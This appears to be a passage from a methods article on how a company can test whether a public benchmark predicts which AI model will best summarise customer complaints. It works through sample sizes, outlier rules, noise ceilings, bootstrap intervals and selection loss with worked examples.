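Five candidates are too few for a useful correlation, so the company has to add other models. These should come from many families and be roughly as strong as the candidates. Old or very small models would raise the correlation without making it more relevant to choosing among the candidates. Every model should get the prompt and settings that the company plans to use.

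The number of systems depends on what the company wants to rule out. If the scores are normally distributed, a rho of 0.8 means that the benchmark orders about 80% of pairs correctly, and a rho of 0.5 means about 67%. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of showing that rho is above 0.5 if it is really 0.8. Using Fisher's transformation,

$$n = 3 + 1.03^2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_1)-\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_0)}\right)^2$$

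where $\rho_1$ is the true correlation and $\rho_0$ is the value to rule out. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success, called power. The transformed values of 0.8 and 0.5 are 1.099 and 0.549, so n = 3 + 1.06 × (2.80/0.549)², or 30.6. The company needs 31 independent systems.

| True rho | Value to rule out | Independent systems needed |
|---|---|---|
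| 0.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 159 |

Ten systems are enough to show that such a benchmark has some predictive value, but not that it predicts well. These figures are slightly optimistic. Deutsch and colleagues use a variance for rho that grows with the correlation, and with that variance the 31 becomes 34.

Because of family ties, 31 models from eight families are worth fewer than 31 independent ones. Survey statisticians have a correction for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household:

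$$n_{\text{needed}} = n_{\text{independent}} \times \big(1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of models per family. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is 0 if models in a family are no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 if they are copies of each other. With three models per family and an ICC of 0.3, the 31 becomes 31 × 1.6, or 50 models from 17 families. The correction was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide for correlations. The company also has to guess the ICC before it has data.

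Adding more models from the same families soon helps very little, because $k$ families provide no more information than $k$/ICC independent systems, however many models they contain. With an ICC of 0.5, ten families are equivalent to at most 20 independent systems, and the company would have to find more families to exceed that.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A company that tries ten benchmarks and three correlation measures will probably find a high correlation somewhere by chance. Before collecting any results, it should name one benchmark, one main statistic and the systems it will include. It should also decide how to check whether the benchmark adds predictive information beyond model size or price, for instance by partial correlation or leave-one-family-out prediction. Researchers who compare benchmarks with each other have to choose a reference benchmark, and that choice can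 change the result a great deal. The company doesn't have to make this choice because it can compare the benchmark with its own complaint data.

The plan also needs a rule for outlying systems, because a few of them can inflate a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* shows this with data from a 2019 machine-translation competition. Twenty-two systems translated English into German, and two were far worse than the rest. Scores from YiSi-2, an automatic measure that compares a translation with the original text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without the two bad systems, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 scores could therefore distinguish the two bad systems from the rest but were no use for ranking the other 20. The correlation for BLEU, the most widely used measure, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

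An outlier can also hide a good relationship. For translation from Gujarati into English, removing one system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

The usual way to find outliers is to measure how many standard deviations each system is from the average, but an extreme system shifts the average and inflates the standard deviation. *Tangled up in BLEU* uses medians instead. If $s_i$ is the downstream score of system $i$,

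$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \operatorname{median}\big(|s-\operatorname{median}(s)|\big)}$$

and a system is an outlier if $z_i$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Take the five systems from the opening example, with downstream scores of 70, 74, 72, 66 and 40. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 0, 4, 2, 4 and 30, with a median of 4. System E's value is therefore −30/5.93, or −5.1, well past the cutoff. None of the others is beyond 0.7.

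The rule uses only downstream scores because removing models whose benchmark and downstream scores disagree would hide the benchmark failures the test is meant to find. For example, a model might do well on the benchmark but write poor summaries. Its summaries could still be bad enough to make it an outlier, so the company should report the correlation with and without outliers. Rho is less sensitive to outliers than Pearson's r, but dropping E still lowered it from 0.70 to 0.40.

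### Noise in the benchmark

A model may lead a benchmark because it was lucky in which questions were included. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck contributes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. When they collected the results, two of the 173 entries were tied for first at 79.2%.

They drew 268 problems at random with replacement, ranked all the entries again, and repeated this 5,000 times. They drew fewer than 500 because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when entries are nearly tied. In each draw, they compared the winner's score on the drawn problems with its score on the full benchmark, and scaled the difference down to allow for the smaller number of problems. The leaders' scores were inflated by about 0.9 points. During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller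 than that.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of draws, and the third-ranked entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier, a group of entries whose ranges of plausible ranks all overlap. If the company's five candidates were all in one such tier, the company could not use the benchmark to choose between them, even if the benchmark closely resembled its work.

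### The noise ceiling

The downstream scores are noisy too, which limits how closely the benchmark and downstream rankings can agree. One way to estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, is to compare a test's ranking on one sample with its rankings on fresh samples of the same size.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) used this check in *BenchBrowser* when they compared two rankings of eight models. One ranking came from an established benchmark for a particular use, such as answering questions about Hinduism. The other came from questions for the same use that their search tool had found in other benchmarks. Low agreement might have meant only that the tool had found too few questions. So they repeatedly drew two samples from the established benchmark, each as large as the set the tool had found, and compared the rankings from the two samples. For most uses, these rankings agreed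 fairly well. Agreement between the established benchmark and the questions from other benchmarks was often much lower and sometimes negative, so noise alone didn't explain the disagreement.

They compute their main ceiling by comparing a sample with the whole established benchmark instead of with another sample. This tends to give a higher ceiling, because the whole benchmark is less noisy and contains the sample.

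The company can do the same with its complaints. Suppose staff judge every model on the same 200 complaints. The company splits these at random into two sets of 100, correlates the models' scores on the two sets, and averages the result over many splits. Say the average is 0.70. That is the agreement between sets of 100, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the agreement expected between two sets of 200:

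$$r_{200} = \frac{2\,r_{100}}{1+r_{100}} = \frac{1.40}{1.70} \approx 0.82$$

A benchmark with no noise of its own could do better than 0.82, up to √0.82, or 0.91, because only one side of the comparison would be noisy. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that make predictions from tables of data, illustrates the difference. It estimates that its ranking, which comes from 108 datasets, has a tau of about 0.90 with the ranking from another 108 datasets of the same kind, but 0.93 with the true ranking.

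If the public benchmark's reliability is 0.95, the highest correlation the company can expect to observe is √(0.82 × 0.95), or 0.88. An observed correlation of 0.66 would then suggest a noise-free correlation of about 0.66/0.88, or 0.75. These formulas strictly apply to Pearson's r, but they are close enough for planning with rho.

Noise in the downstream scores also raises the number of systems needed. If the scores have a reliability of 0.7, true correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 shrink to about 0.67 and 0.42, and telling them apart takes 66 independent systems instead of 31. Reducing the noise by judging more complaints may therefore be easier than finding 35 more independent systems.

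### Resampling systems, items or both

Once it has the scores, the company computes the correlation and a confidence interval around it. Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to bootstrap the interval, and the right one depends on what the company wants the result to generalise to.

| What to redraw | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Systems | Other models like these, on the same questions and complaints |
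| Items | The same models, on other questions and complaints |
| Both | Other models, on other questions and complaints |

If the company only wants to know how well the benchmark ranks these particular models, redrawing items is enough. If it plans to use the benchmark to choose among next year's models, it should redraw the models as well, in whole families rather than one at a time.

Deutsch and colleagues had automatic scores and human ratings for the same summaries, so they could resample the scores and ratings together. The company's benchmark questions and complaints are different items, so it has to resample them separately.

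To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split both the systems and the documents in half. They computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Redraw items | 58% to 70% |
| Redraw systems | 76% to 81% |
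| Redraw both | 82% to 98% |
| Fisher's transformation | 72% to 87% |

They expected a good method's 95% intervals to contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time, so they preferred redrawing both systems and items. That target is too high because the other half's correlation is also noisy. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, redrawing only systems gives intervals that are slightly too narrow, while redrawing both gives intervals that are about right on one dataset and too wide on the other two. Redrawing only items gives intervals that are clearly too narrow when the systems will change.

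### Selection loss

Selection loss is the downstream score that a buyer gives up by taking the benchmark's winner, like the 4 points lost by choosing A over B in the opening example:

$$L = \max_i y_i - y_w$$

where $y_i$ is the downstream score of system $i$ and $w$ is the system that ranks first on the benchmark. Statisticians call this simple regret.

Suppose a benchmark ranks six models, and the company measures the percentage of right decisions on two kinds of complaint.

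| Benchmark rank | Billing complaints | Delivery complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7 | 78 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 90 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 76 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 73 |
| 5 | 80.9 | 70 |
| 6 | 80.5 | 66 |
| **Spearman's rho** | **−0.09** | **0.94** |
| **Selection loss** | **0.3** | **12** |
| **Average loss from a random choice** | **0.4** | **14.5** |

For billing complaints, the benchmark's ranking is useless, but the company loses almost nothing by following it because all six models are about equally good. For delivery complaints, the ranking is correct except that the top two models are swapped. Rho is therefore 0.94, but the top-ranked model scores 12 points below the best one, and choosing it is hardly better than choosing a model at random.

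*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict in real data on 43 image-recognition models. It compared six methods for choosing a model for a new task without testing the models on that task. In 43% of comparisons between two methods, the method that ranked the top models more accurately, by Kendall's tau, picked the worse model.

One of the six methods chose the model that scored highest on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark. Its selection loss averaged 7.2 points over 22 tasks, compared with 5.8 points for choosing the model with the best average on all the other datasets. These are not language models, but the comparison suggests that a buyer may lose less by averaging several benchmarks than by relying on the most famous one.

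A single selection loss is very uncertain because it depends on one top-scoring model. The company can get a more stable estimate by drawing five of its 50 models at random, calculating the loss from choosing the one with the highest benchmark score, and repeating this thousands of times. The average is the expected loss for a buyer choosing among five such models.

Like the best benchmark score, the best observed downstream score is likely to be partly luck, which makes the loss look too large. To avoid this, the company can use half of the complaints to identify the best model and the other half to measure how far the benchmark's winner falls behind it.

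### Reporting the result

The report should give the number of models and families, the correlation with its interval and noise ceiling, and the selection loss next to the loss from a random choice. It should also include separate results for models about as strong as the candidates, and a scatter plot, because very different patterns can produce the same correlation.

Buyers also want to know how big a lead on the benchmark has to be to predict better quality. *Tangled up in BLEU* examines this for pairs of translation systems. When one system had a statistically significant lead of less than 3 BLEU points, people saw no significant difference in quality in more than half of cases. With a lead of 3 to 5 points, they saw none in about a quarter of cases. The company could make the same kind of table for its benchmark, showing how often leads of various sizes corresponded to better summaries.

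### When there are only five candidates

Judging 50 models on 200 complaints takes 10,000 judgements. That may be worthwhile for an industry group, or for a company that chooses a new model every few months. A company that only has to choose once among five models is better off testing the five directly than running a benchmark study. With 150 complaints, that takes 750 judgements.

All five models should summarise the same complaints, so that none scores lower because it was given harder ones. No staff member should judge two summaries of the same complaint, because they would already know what the complaint was about when they read the second.

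The number of complaints needed to tell two models apart is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D-g^2)}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the true gap between their scores and $D$ is the share of complaints on which exactly one of them leads to the right decision. If $D$ is 20%, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 150 complaints, and a gap of 5 points takes about 620.

The company can still choose the model with the highest score without proving that it is the best. It is likely to choose wrongly only when the models are close, and then the mistake makes little difference. With two candidates and 150 complaints, the expected loss is at most about 0.6 points, whatever the true gap. With five candidates, the expected loss is at most roughly 1.4 points, which is still within the two points the company was willing to lose.

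The company may need fewer judgements if it chooses which complaints to use. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them. Every candidate answers each incoming prompt, and the program treats each answer in turn as if it were the correct one. If the candidates' scores would then differ a lot, the program is more likely to ask a person for the correct answer, because that answer would help to separate the candidates. When the program chooses a prompt that it was unlikely to choose, it gives that prompt extra weight so that the selection doesn't bias the result.

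In tests on ten datasets with more than 130 models, the method found the best or nearly best model with up to 72% fewer human answers than the alternatives. The reduction might be smaller for the company, because 72% was the best case and Turrin and colleagues scored the models by how closely their answers resembled a reference text. Two complaint summaries can differ in wording and still lead staff to the same decision.
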